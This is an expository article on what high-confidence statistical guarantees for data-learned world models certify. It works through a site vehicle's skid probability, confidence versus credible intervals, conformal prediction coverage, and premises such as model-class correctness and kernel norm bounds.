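# What a high-confidence guarantee on a world model learned from data does and does not certify

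## How a model learned from data is used to verify safety

A world model is a mathematical description of how an environment responds to a system's actions. To verify safety, engineers use a program that takes the model and a controller and computes the probability that the controlled system reaches a failure state. They then compare that probability with a limit they have set. Traditional verification starts from a model whose probabilities are exact. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for a vehicle on wet ground or a drone in gusty wind, so engineers estimate them from recorded data, and the result is qualified by a statement of the form "with probability at least 1−δ, the true dynamics lie in this set". Researchers have built models this way for emergency braking, drone flight and spacecraft control, and the research programme called guaranteed safe AI would extend the same form of argument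 to advanced AI systems.

To verify safety, one records transitions, counts them, turns the counts into intervals, combines the intervals into a model, and computes the worst case the model allows.

### States, actions and transition probabilities

The standard model for this purpose is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a finite set of actions the system can take. For each state and action, a fixed list of transition probabilities gives the chance that the action leads to each possible next state. These probabilities add up to one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Once the engineers choose a policy, chance alone determines which state follows each action, so the probability of ever reaching a failure state is a definite number.

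Suppose a site vehicle brakes hard at a crossing. The state is "approaching the crossing", the action is "brake hard", and the next state is either "stopped" or "skidding". The only unknown in this model is the probability p that the vehicle skids, since it stops with probability 1−p. The site's safety requirement is that p be below 0.02 per approach.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not change the probabilities of what comes next. For the vehicle, this means that the chance of a skid on this approach is the same whether or not it skidded on the last one. The assumption also makes the statistics manageable. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses it to cut long recorded trajectories into separate experiments, each consisting of one visit to a state, one action and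 the next state.

An MDP with unknown probabilities involves two kinds of uncertainty, which Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The first is randomness in the system, which no amount of data removes. Even someone who knows the coin's bias exactly cannot tell how the next toss will land. The second is not knowing the bias, and more tosses reduce this uncertainty. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, one can conclude that the bias probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. This range is an uncertainty set, meaning the set of probabilities that the analysis still treats as possible given the data.

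### From counts to intervals

Kueffner and colleagues call the common procedure sample-infer-solve. The first step is to run or observe the system and record each transition as a triple of state, action and next state. The second is to infer intervals for the transition probabilities from these records. The third is to use the intervals to compute bounds on the quantity of interest, such as the probability of failure.

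The inference step begins by estimating each transition probability from counts. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) treats each triple of state, action and next state as an independent yes-or-no trial, in which the action either led to that next state or did not. The estimate is the number of times the next state followed, divided by the number of times the action occurred in that state. If the site has records of 100,000 hard brakings and the vehicle skidded in 1,000 of them, the estimate of p is 0.01.

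That ratio cannot carry a safety claim alone, because another 100,000 brakings would have given a slightly different one. The usual remedy is an interval around it. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far the average of n independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. For a transition that has n recorded trials, it gives an interval that reaches to either side of the estimate by

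√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Here δ is the risk of error the analyst will accept. The formula holds whatever the true probability is. Halving the interval's width takes four times as much data, because n is under the square root. A much smaller δ widens the interval only moderately, since δ is inside a logarithm.

For the vehicle, with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the half-width is √(ln 200 / 200,000), or about 0.0051, so the interval for the skid probability runs from about 0.0049 to 0.0151. With little data, the same formula gives an interval too wide to be very informative. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die thrown five times without showing a one. At δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees only that the probability of a one is between 0 and 0.55.

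Hoeffding's interval is also wider than necessary. The inequality applies to any bounded quantity, but a transition count follows a binomial distribution, which has intervals designed for it. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains exactly those values of p for which a count as extreme as the observed one would not be too improbable. For the skid records, it would run from roughly 0.0092 to 0.0108. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend this interval, or a corrected form of the Wilson interval, over Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's is good enough for the example and can be calculated in one line.

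In a larger model, all the intervals must be right at once, so the analyst divides δ equally among the unknown transition probabilities. The chance that any interval is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below δ. No division is necessary in the braking model. As Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, when a state and action have only two possible successors, an interval for one gives the interval for the other, so the two are right or wrong together.

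Dividing δ among many transitions widens each interval only moderately. If the skid were one of a million transitions, its share of δ would be 0.00000001. With the same 100,000 records, the half-width would grow from 0.0051 to 0.0098, and the upper end of the interval would be 0.0198, still just inside the site's limit.

### The interval MDP and its worst case

An interval MDP is an MDP in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. It represents every ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities lie in those intervals and sum to one for each state and action. The idea predates the current interest in learned models. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces it to interval Markov chains in formal verification and "bounded-parameter" MDPs in AI research, and names PRISM and Storm as tools that implement the necessary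 algorithms.

In most real systems, quantities such as position and speed vary continuously, so the analyst first divides the space of possible values into regions and treats each region as one state. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) verified drone models built this way with up to 2,430 states and about 15 million transitions.

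Part of the model can come from equations instead of data. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied an automatic emergency braking system in a driving simulator, with a neural network that detects obstacles. They modelled the controller and the car's motion from equations. No usable equations exist for the detector's behaviour, so they modelled only that part with intervals estimated from labelled data. The braking example at the crossing is similar to theirs but much simpler.

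Robust verification means computing a bound on the probability of failure that holds for every model in the uncertainty set. A common way to picture the computation is a game. The policy chooses actions, and an imagined opponent, whom researchers call nature, chooses the transition probabilities, within the intervals, so as to make failure as likely as possible. For a fixed policy, write V(s) for the worst-case probability of failure from state s. Then V is 1 in failure states, 0 in states from which failure is impossible, and everywhere else

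V(s) = max over allowed μ of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′),

where μ is a list of transition probabilities that respects the intervals for s and the chosen action, and the sum runs over the next states s′. Finding the maximum is easy when there are only intervals to respect. Nature gives every next state its minimum probability and hands out what remains to the most dangerous next states first, up to their maximum. A program repeats this update for all states until the values settle.

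In the braking model, V is 1 for "skidding" and 0 for "stopped". The worst case occurs when the skid probability is at the top of its interval, which gives a value of 0.0151. This is below 0.02, so the requirement is verified.

The same computation works for longer runs, such as ten approaches. The worst-case chance of at least one skid is 0.0151 for the last approach, about 0.030 for the last two together, and about 0.14 for all ten. A bound that looks acceptable per approach may be far too high per shift, so a requirement has to specify the unit it applies to.

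A theorem in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) connects the computed bound to the actual vehicle. It states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the true transition probabilities lie in the learned set. Consequently, for any policy and any starting state, the worst-case value computed on the learned set bounds the true value, again with probability at least 1−δ. The computed value is a lower bound when it measures performance, as in the paper, and an upper bound when it measures failure.

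Only the first part, the claim that the set contains the true system, needs statistics. If that claim holds, the second part follows, because the maximum failure probability over the set cannot be smaller than the true system's own.

The theorem also covers models whose unknown probabilities are related. In the paper's example, a Mars rover communicates over two satellite channels of unknown reliability. At each position the chance of successful contact is a known weighted sum of the two reliabilities, so data from one position also help estimate the chance at the others. Schnitzer and colleagues translate the intervals into constraints on the two reliabilities and discard every combination that violates any of them. The remaining set is smaller than the one from separate intervals and gives tighter bounds from the same data at the same confidence level, but the analyst has to know the weights.

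### Two different probabilities

The vehicle's certificate contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse, especially because δ and the observed skid rate both happen to be 0.01 in this example. The first probability, δ, is the risk that the interval computed from the data misses the true skid probability. The second, β, is the failure probability that remains in the model, which here is the computed bound of 0.0151 on the chance of a skid at any one approach.

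Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, nest two probabilities in the same way (they write α for δ). With confidence 1−δ in the data set from which they built the model, the system produces a safe run with probability at least 1−β. The probability 1−β applies to each new approach the vehicle makes, while the confidence 1−δ applies to the data collection, which happened once. If the data misled the procedure, the certificate puts no limit on the true skid probability, which could be 0.016 or 0.3.

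The analyst chooses δ, and β comes out of the computation. Some variations on the example, all with an observed skid rate of one in a hundred, show how the two depend on each other and on the amount of data:

| Recorded brakings | δ | Half-width | β | Below 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0163 | 0.0263 | no |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.0151 | yes |
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0085 | 0.0185 | yes |
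| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | yes |

More data bring β down towards the vehicle's real skid probability but no further, because measuring more precisely does not make a vehicle that skids once in a hundred approaches skid less often. Tightening δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises β only from 0.0151 to 0.0185, and the requirement still holds.

### The premises

The theorem holds under a number of premises, that is, conditions that its derivation assumes and does not establish:

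- The true system is one of the models that the learning procedure can represent.
- The analyst knows which next states are possible from each state and action.
- The recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next.
- The transition probabilities do not change over time.
- The environment in which the system operates is the one that produced the data.
- The recorded transitions are independent samples, or the process forgets its past quickly enough for a corrected interval to apply.
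- The analyst uses the data only in the way planned before seeing them.

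## What the probability 1−δ refers to

The interval for the vehicle's skid probability runs from 0.0049 to 0.0151, with δ = 0.01. The 99% in the theorem behind it describes the procedure that turns records into intervals, and it applies before anyone has seen the records. The theorem does not support the natural reading that the true value has a 99% probability of lying between those two numbers.

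### What varies and what stays fixed

The vehicle's true skid probability p is fixed, but the interval depends on which brakings the site happened to record. The interval would have shifted if the site had recorded 970 or 1,040 skids instead of 1,000. The phrase "with probability at least 1−δ" refers to all the data collections that could have occurred. Whatever p is, at least 99% of them lead to an interval that contains p.

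The other data collections need not take place. *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019) points out that the confidence level is a proportion of the possible intervals and can be interpreted without imagining a long series of studies. If there is a series, the studies in it can differ. An assessor who computes 99% intervals for a thousand different vehicles, drones and detectors, each from its own data, can expect at least 990 of the intervals to contain the true value.

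The level 1−δ is a minimum, and the actual coverage of Hoeffding's interval is higher when the true skid probability p is small. If p is 0.01, the half-width of 0.0051 is about sixteen times the standard deviation of the estimate, so the coverage is practically 100%. The engineers cannot quote that figure, because it depends on p, which they don't know.

### From the procedure to one interval

The tempting argument, for a 95% procedure, has two premises and a conclusion:

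1. In at least 95% of data collections, the procedure yields an interval that contains the true value.
2. This interval came from one use of the procedure.
3. So this interval contains the true value with probability at least 95%.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the fundamental confidence fallacy. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The argument also needs the premise that nothing anyone knows about this particular data collection makes success more or less likely than usual. The data themselves often contradict that premise.

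A procedure can ignore the brakings and still have exactly 95% coverage for every p. It returns the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 0.95 and the empty set otherwise. But nobody who sees the output would give it a 95% chance of containing p, because the whole range always does and the empty set never does. Morey and colleagues use a 50% version of this example. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, likewise warns that a valid procedure may produce intervals that almost certainly miss the true value, provided it does so rarely enough.

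The example becomes worse for safety if the procedure returns the single value 0 instead of the empty set. Coverage is still 95% for any vehicle that can skid at all. However, the procedure certifies that p is below 0.02 exactly when it returns 0, so every certificate for such a vehicle rests on a wrong interval.

Even procedures that look sensible can have this defect. Morey and colleagues' main example, taken from older statistical literature, is a ten-metre submersible that has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle. Two air bubbles rise from independent random points along its length, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch. One statistician proposes using the interval between the bubbles to locate the hatch. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the bubbles are on opposite sides half the time,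 and the interval has 50% coverage.

Suppose the bubbles appear at 0.5 and 9.5 metres. Bubbles nine metres apart must have come from near the two ends, so the hatch is certainly between them. If the bubbles are instead half a metre apart, the hatch could be almost anywhere within a 9.5-metre stretch, and only about 5% of intervals between bubbles this close contain it. A second procedure, whose interval always extends 1.46 metres to either side of the bubbles' midpoint, also has 50% coverage overall, but its interval contains the hatch about 31% of the time when the bubbles are half a metre apart.

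The two intervals have the same midpoint, so for these close bubbles one lies inside the other. If each contained the hatch with probability 50%, the hatch would have zero probability of lying in the outer interval but outside the inner one. Nothing about the submersible justifies that conclusion, which follows only from treating both confidence levels as probabilities about the hatch.

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who developed confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the true value still has the stated probability of lying between the limits once a sample has fixed them. The answer, he wrote in a passage quoted by Morey and colleagues, "is obviously in the negative". Neyman treated the true value as a constant, so once the limits are also fixed, nothing random is left and the probability is either 0 or 1. Neyman (1956) later made the general point that a valid statement about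 a random quantity usually stops being valid when one replaces the quantity with the value it took. For example, a fair die has a one-sixth probability of showing a six, but that probability no longer describes the result once the die has landed on four.

Neyman instead proposed a rule of behaviour, which is to act as if the true value were in the interval. Anyone who always follows this rule will be right at the stated rate.

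### How often researchers misread intervals

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) tested how well psychologists understand this. The study gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. The questionnaire presented a fictitious professor's 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, followed by six statements. All six were false, and the instructions made clear that this was possible.

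Among the researchers, 59% accepted the statement that the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability, as did 58% of the first-year students, who had not yet taken a course on statistical inference. On average, researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements and first-year students accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers marked all six as false.

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) later found similar results in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of about twelve studies of confidence intervals with more than 5,700 participants. Misreadings were common in every group, and experience did not reliably reduce them. Most of the participants were students, researchers or clinicians, so the rate among engineers who verify control systems may differ.

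García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the questionnaire's design may have produced the result, because all of its statements were false. They repeated the survey with two more statements that they considered correct. According to Lytsy and colleagues, other statisticians dispute those statements, because one of them again assigns a probability of 0.95 to an interval already observed.

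Other critics suggested that respondents had a different but legitimate meaning of "probability" in mind. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, answered that no choice of word removes the difficulty. Suppose ten measurements give the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and we then learn from a reliable source that the measurements vary 1.4 times as much in this sample as in the population. Such intervals contain the true mean in 95% of all samples, but in 99.8% of samples with that much excess variation. The interval belongs to both groups, and the definition of a confidence interval does not determine which percentage applies to it.

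The charitable explanation also fits the responses poorly. Fifty-eight percent of the researchers agreed that if one repeated the experiment over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* calls this statement nonsense. The true mean and the two endpoints are fixed, so the mean would fall between them either in every repetition or in none.

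### When 1−δ is a reasonable degree of belief

The guarantee is still useful. A regulator who receives intervals from many manufacturers has good reason to want a procedure whose error rate stays below a known limit, whatever the true values are, and that doesn't require agreement on prior beliefs.

Some statisticians go further and defend assigning a probability to a single interval. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, argues that the theory of confidence intervals allows that probability to be something other than 0 or 1 after the data are in. A related paper, *Confidence as Forecast* (2026), distinguishes three things: whether an interval contains the truth, the design's average success rate, and a forecast of success based on whatever information the statistician has. For example, one half is a sensible forecast of heads for someone who has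 not looked at a coin that has already landed under a cup.

It is hard to say when the forecast should equal the confidence level. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, treat the level as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the interval contains the true value. The forecast should equal the level if that price is fair, which means that nobody can use some feature of the data to find a consistently better price and make a risk-free profit by betting against the original price.

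Their example has an unknown whole number θ and two independent draws, each equally likely to be θ−1, θ or θ+1. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger contains θ with probability 7/9, or about 78%. If the draws are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so the fair price of a bet that the interval contains θ is 1. If both draws are 3, the interval is the single number 3, and the fair price is 1/3. A price based on the distance between the draws is better than 7/9 in every case.

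Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, no such feature exists when the stated confidence uses all the information in the data. The vehicle comes close to this case. If brakings are independent and the skid probability is constant, the number of skids contains all the information about p in the records. The theorem assumes a continuous measurement and a count is discrete, but with a thousand skids the difference is small. The confidence level of an interval designed for counts, such as Clopper-Pearson, is then close to a fair betting rate.

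This holds only for someone who knows nothing beyond the data and the statistical model. Engineers usually know more, such as how similar controllers have performed.

### Screening many controllers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate controllers for the vehicle, and only 10 of them meet the skid limit. The developer tests each controller on its own fresh data set at δ = 0.05. Assume that unsafe controllers pass 5% of the time, the most the procedure allows, and that safe ones pass 95% of the time.

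On average, 49.5 of the 990 unsafe controllers and 9.5 of the 10 safe ones pass. The developer ends up with about 59 certificates, and about 84% of them are wrong even though every test was valid.

In general, let π be the share of candidates that are safe and w the chance that a safe one passes. The share of wrong certificates is then about

(1−π)δ / ( (1−π)δ + πw ).

The confidence level fixes δ and has no bearing on π. In the following variations, w is 0.95 throughout:

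| Safe candidates per 1,000 | δ | Unsafe ones that pass | Safe ones that pass | Wrong certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 500 | 0.05 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 9.5 | 9% |

The 84% is a worst case for these numbers, because unsafe controllers pass at the full rate only if they are barely over the limit and the interval is no wider than necessary. A controller that skids in 5% of approaches would almost never pass a test with 100,000 brakings. But a developer who has tuned all the candidates to look good against the same limit may well have many that are barely over it.

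The guarantee bounds the chance that a candidate is unsafe and passes. That chance is 4.95% here, within the permitted 5%. A buyer wants to know how likely a controller is to be unsafe given that it passed, which is 4.95% divided by the 5.9% of candidates that pass, or about 84%. The same distinction arises when an optimiser uses a learned constraint in place of the real one. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) derives a bound of α on the probability that a random candidate solution is accepted but violates the real constraint. If few candidates are acceptable, the share of violations among those accepted can be much larger than α.

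### Credible sets and the prior they need

Someone who knows that 10 in 1,000 candidates are safe can calculate that a controller with a certificate has about a 16% probability of being safe. This Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possibility before the test, and uses the test result to update it to a posterior probability. A credible set contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability, given the prior and the data. For someone who accepts the prior and the model, a 95% credible interval from 0.005 to 0.015 means that p lies in that range with probability 95%.

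A Bayesian statistician on the support ship would start by treating all hatch positions as equally likely. The bubbles rule out every position more than five metres from either of them, and the middle half of the remaining range is a 50% credible interval. This interval is 4.75 metres wide if the bubbles are half a metre apart, and half a metre wide if they are nine metres apart. It has a 50% probability of containing the hatch in both cases, and its width reflects how precisely the hatch can be located from the bubbles.

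The posterior probability depends on the prior, especially when data are scarce. Suppose a new vehicle has braked hard 100 times without a skid, and let p be the probability that it skids when it brakes hard. If the engineers start by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior probability that p is below 0.02 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰¹, or about 87%. If they also count their experience with similar vehicles as another 100 brakings without a skid, the probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰¹, or about 98%. Someone who doubts that the vehicles are similar has no reason to accept the second figure. With 100,000 recorded brakings, the two priors would give almost the same probability.

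Even a flat prior makes an assumption about which values are likely. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also titled *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals*, describes a medical study that estimates an odds ratio, a measure of how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.2, and under a flat prior the same range is a 95% credible interval. Real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2, so the flat prior gives far too much weight to large effects.

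Credible sets also lack the guarantee that confidence sets have. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) notes that if one generates many data sets from a fixed true value, the share of credible intervals that contain it will not generally match the stated probability. If the prior gives almost no weight to high skid probabilities and the vehicle skids often, a 99% credible interval from a short test may miss the true skid probability nearly every time. A regulator who distrusts the manufacturer's prior has a reason to ask for a confidence set as well.

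### Average coverage and coverage for one data set

A stated probability can also average over more than the reader expects. The clearest example is conformal prediction, which sets prediction ranges from held-out data. Its common "split" form trains a predictor, such as a model of stopping distances, and then measures the predictor's errors on m separate calibration cases. For a target error rate α, it sorts those errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1−α)(m+1), rounded up. The range for a new case extends by that amount on either side of the prediction.

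The range contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds for any predictor, even with a small calibration set. But the probability is an average over both the new case and the calibration set. An engineer who calibrates once and then uses the system for years has only one calibration set, and the probability for that set may be below 1−α.

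Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images and calibrated it many times for 90% coverage, each time with a different set of images. Averaged over the calibration sets, coverage exceeded 90%, as the theory guarantees. But with 10 images per set, 19% of the sets led to coverage below 85%. With 200 images per set, this shortfall disappeared.

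One can check the 19% by hand. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) states the standard result that, for independent data without ties, the coverage from one calibration set behaves like one value in a sorted list of random numbers between 0 and 1. With ten cases and a 90% target, the rule picks the largest error, so coverage behaves like the largest of ten random numbers. Coverage therefore falls below 85% with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and averages 10/11, or about 91%.

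A guarantee with two parameters separates the two sources of chance. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, cites a bound under which coverage for later cases is at least 1−α−γ, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²) over the n calibration cases. Under this bound, about 920 calibration cases give 99% confidence that coverage is at least 85% when the target is 90%. The vehicle's certificate already has this form, with separate parameters δ and β.

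Small calibration sets are often unavoidable. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aircraft design, where engineers want error ranges for each region of the aircraft but have few data points for some regions. The paper proposes a calibration method that gives a probabilistic guarantee for the coverage of the one predictor in use.

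Even with a large calibration set, the coverage guarantee is still an average over new cases. *Marginally Useful* (2026) shows a prediction band with 90% coverage overall that contains nearly all outcomes where the noise is small and far fewer than 90% where it is large. Suppose one approach in ten is on wet ground. A method that is always right on dry ground and right half the time on wet ground has 95% coverage. Colombo notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the target coverage for every input from a finite calibration set. One of the general bounds Colombo derives ensures only that, at a 95% target, at least nine inputs in ten have coverage of 50% or more.

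## The premise that the true system is among the models considered

Under the theorem behind the vehicle's certificate, the learned set contains the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1−δ. But a learning procedure can choose only from its model class, the models it can represent. If the true system is not in that class, the learned set cannot contain it, however much data is collected.

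Suppose the site wants to let the vehicle approach the crossing at 40 km/h, but all its records come from 20 km/h. The engineers assume that the skid probability is proportional to speed, p = c·v, so they only have to estimate the constant c. In reality the probability grows with the square of the speed, from 0.01 at 20 km/h to 0.04 at 40 km/h. Under the engineers' formula, doubling the interval for 20 km/h gives the interval for 40 km/h. With δ = 0.01 and an observed skid rate of one in a hundred, the results are:

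| Records at 20 km/h | Interval at 20 km/h | Interval at 40 km/h | Contains 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.0263 | 0 to 0.0526 | yes |
| 100,000 | 0.0049 to 0.0151 | 0.0097 to 0.0303 | no |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0095 to 0.0105 | 0.0190 to 0.0210 | no |

The stated confidence is 99% throughout. With 10,000 records, the interval for 40 km/h almost always contains the true value, but only because it is so wide. With 100,000 or more, it almost never does, because the additional data narrow the interval around 0.02, the value that the best-fitting formula gives, and the true rate of skidding is twice that.

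The claim that the skid probability at 40 km/h lies between 0.019 and 0.021 is false. No single value of c describes this vehicle, so c has no true value that could lie between 0.000475 and 0.000525.

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its own method. If the model class is too small to contain the true dynamics, the safety guarantee holds for the best approximation within the class. For the vehicle, that approximation is the formula that gives 0.02 at 40 km/h. A guarantee about the formula limits the vehicle's actual skid rate only if we also know how far the formula can be from that rate.

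### What a known formula buys

The engineers' formula is a small example of a parametric MDP (pMDP), in which each transition probability is a known expression in a few unknown parameters. The Mars rover with two satellite channels is another. Schnitzer and colleagues assume "a true but unknown MDP M, obtained by instantiating a known pMDP", so they treat the expressions as correct and only the parameter values as unknown.

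In return, the analyst can pool the records of all transitions that have the same expression, and divide δ among the distinct expressions instead of among all the transitions. For a transition with no records, the formula can also narrow the interval, which would otherwise run from 0 to 1. In the vehicle example, the engineers can learn about 40 km/h from data at 20 km/h only by relying on the formula, so they cannot get the narrow interval without the risk that the formula is wrong.

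Records from both speeds would expose this mistake. With 100,000 from each, no value of c fits both intervals, so the learned set is empty. A milder mistake is harder to notice. If the true skid probability at 40 km/h were 0.03, some values of c would fit both intervals, and they would give a skid probability at 20 km/h between about 0.012 and 0.015, while the true value is 0.01. The set is small because the formula is wrong, but its size could be mistaken for a sign of precise measurement.

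### What the analyst must know about possible transitions

An interval MDP without formulas needs a weaker premise. Each transition has its own interval, so the class contains every combination of probabilities, provided the list of possible next states is right. The braking model lists "stopped" and "skidding" but has no state for the brakes failing to respond. If that sometimes happens, the worst-case bound of 0.0151 does not account for it.

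Kueffner and colleagues sort verification methods by what the analyst knows beforehand. In the "white box" setting, the analyst knows all the transition probabilities. In the "grey box" setting, the analyst knows the support for each state and action, which is the set of next states with non-zero probability. In the "black box" setting, the analyst doesn't know the support but knows a lower bound, p_min, on every non-zero transition probability. A fourth possibility is that the analyst knows nothing about the transitions.

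Suilen and colleagues "assume that the underlying graph of the true MDP is known", that is, which transitions have nonzero probability. This leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. A model with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000,000 conceivable transitions, but only 15,000 if each action has three known successors. With 100,000 records per action and δ = 0.01, the half-width of each interval falls only modestly, from about 0.0102 to 0.0086. The main benefit is that the analyst can tell from the graph alone which states can never lead to failure, and can therefore give guarantees about unlimited time.

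Someone who knows nothing about the transitions cannot give such guarantees. Suppose the site vehicle has made a million approaches without a collision, and let q be the probability that an approach leads to a transition into a collision. If q is 0, the vehicle will never collide. If q is above 0, however small, and the vehicle keeps driving, it will eventually collide with probability 1. But if q is 0.0000001, a million approaches without a collision would still have a probability of about 90%, so the records hardly distinguish this case from one where q is 0.

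A guarantee for a limited period is still possible. After a million approaches without a collision, we can say with 99% confidence that q is below about 0.0000046. The chance of a collision in the next 10,000 approaches is then at most about 4.5%.

Knowing p_min restores the long-run guarantee. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.00001, a million approaches would miss a given outcome with a probability of only about 0.00005, so the engineers can conclude with high confidence that collisions are impossible. Kueffner and colleagues describe the general procedure. The analyst reserves part of δ for finding the support, computes a lower bound for the probability of each successor seen so far, and collects data until these bounds add up to at least 1 − p_min. The remaining probability is then too small for another successor, so the analyst can continue as if the support had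 been known from the start.

Kueffner and colleagues consider p_min a fairly light assumption in many realistic cases, such as chemical reaction systems, where bounds on the reaction rates are typically known. But they also cite the view that a lower bound on error rates is hard to justify, even though the possible transitions are known. Rare hazards on a work site look more like error rates. An analyst who sets p_min to 0.00001 assumes that no hazard is rarer than that, though nothing about vehicles guarantees this.

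Knowing the support may not be enough either. Suilen and colleagues keep the lower end of every interval at or above a small number ε, so that no listed transition can have probability zero. Their guarantee that the learned set contains the true MDP requires ε to be smaller than the smallest true probability, although they write that it need not be. If ε is 0.00001, for example, no interval can contain a true probability of 0.000001. Kueffner and colleagues list a positive lower bound on each transition's probability among the premises of this method. The error matters most when the rare transition leads to safety, because the model then overstates the chance of escape.

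If the analyst also uses the model to find the best policy, the list of available actions has to be complete too, because one missing action can completely change the best achievable value.

### Smoothness as a premise for continuous dynamics

When states are continuous, engineers often directly estimate the unknown function, such as the one that maps speed and braking force to the next speed. A common method, Gaussian process regression, uses noisy measurements at some inputs to compute a best estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every input x. The confidence tube is the band μ(x) ± β·σ(x), and the guarantee is that the whole function lies inside it with probability at least 1−δ.

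No finite β can guarantee this without a further premise, because the function might have a narrow spike between two measured inputs. The usual premise is that the function is smooth in a particular sense. The analyst chooses a kernel, which is a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and gives each function in it a norm. Rougher functions have larger norms. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) states the standard assumption: the unknown function belongs to the space of a known kernel, and its norm is at most a known number B. The multiplier then has the form

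β = B + (a term for the noise),

where the noise term depends on δ, the data and a bound on the strength of the noise. The probability δ covers only the noise in the measurements. It does not include the risk that B is too small.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this premise to a system's dynamics by assuming that a prior model of them is wrong by at most a known amount, measured in the kernel's norm. The paper argues that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption.

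B is hard to find. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that data provide only a lower bound on the norm. We can compute the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the measured points, but the true function may be rougher between them. The size of B is also hard to judge intuitively because the norm depends on the kernel. In the paper's examples, the same sine wave has a norm of about 4.5, 21 or 65 under three kernels from one family.

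Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still describes finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative as an open problem. One of its practical suggestions is to multiply the norm of the fitted function by a safety factor greater than 1, but the data do not determine how large that factor should be.

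The kernel has its own settings, such as the distance over which function values remain closely related. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that wrong settings have led to safety violations. Many researchers therefore fix these settings in advance, but it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

### What happens when the bound is wrong

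Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences for SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying settings on the real machine. SafeOpt uses the lower edge of the confidence tube to decide which settings are safe. The published implementations the researchers knew of did not compute a valid β. Several used a constant 2, 3 or 4 instead, which voids the theoretical guarantee.

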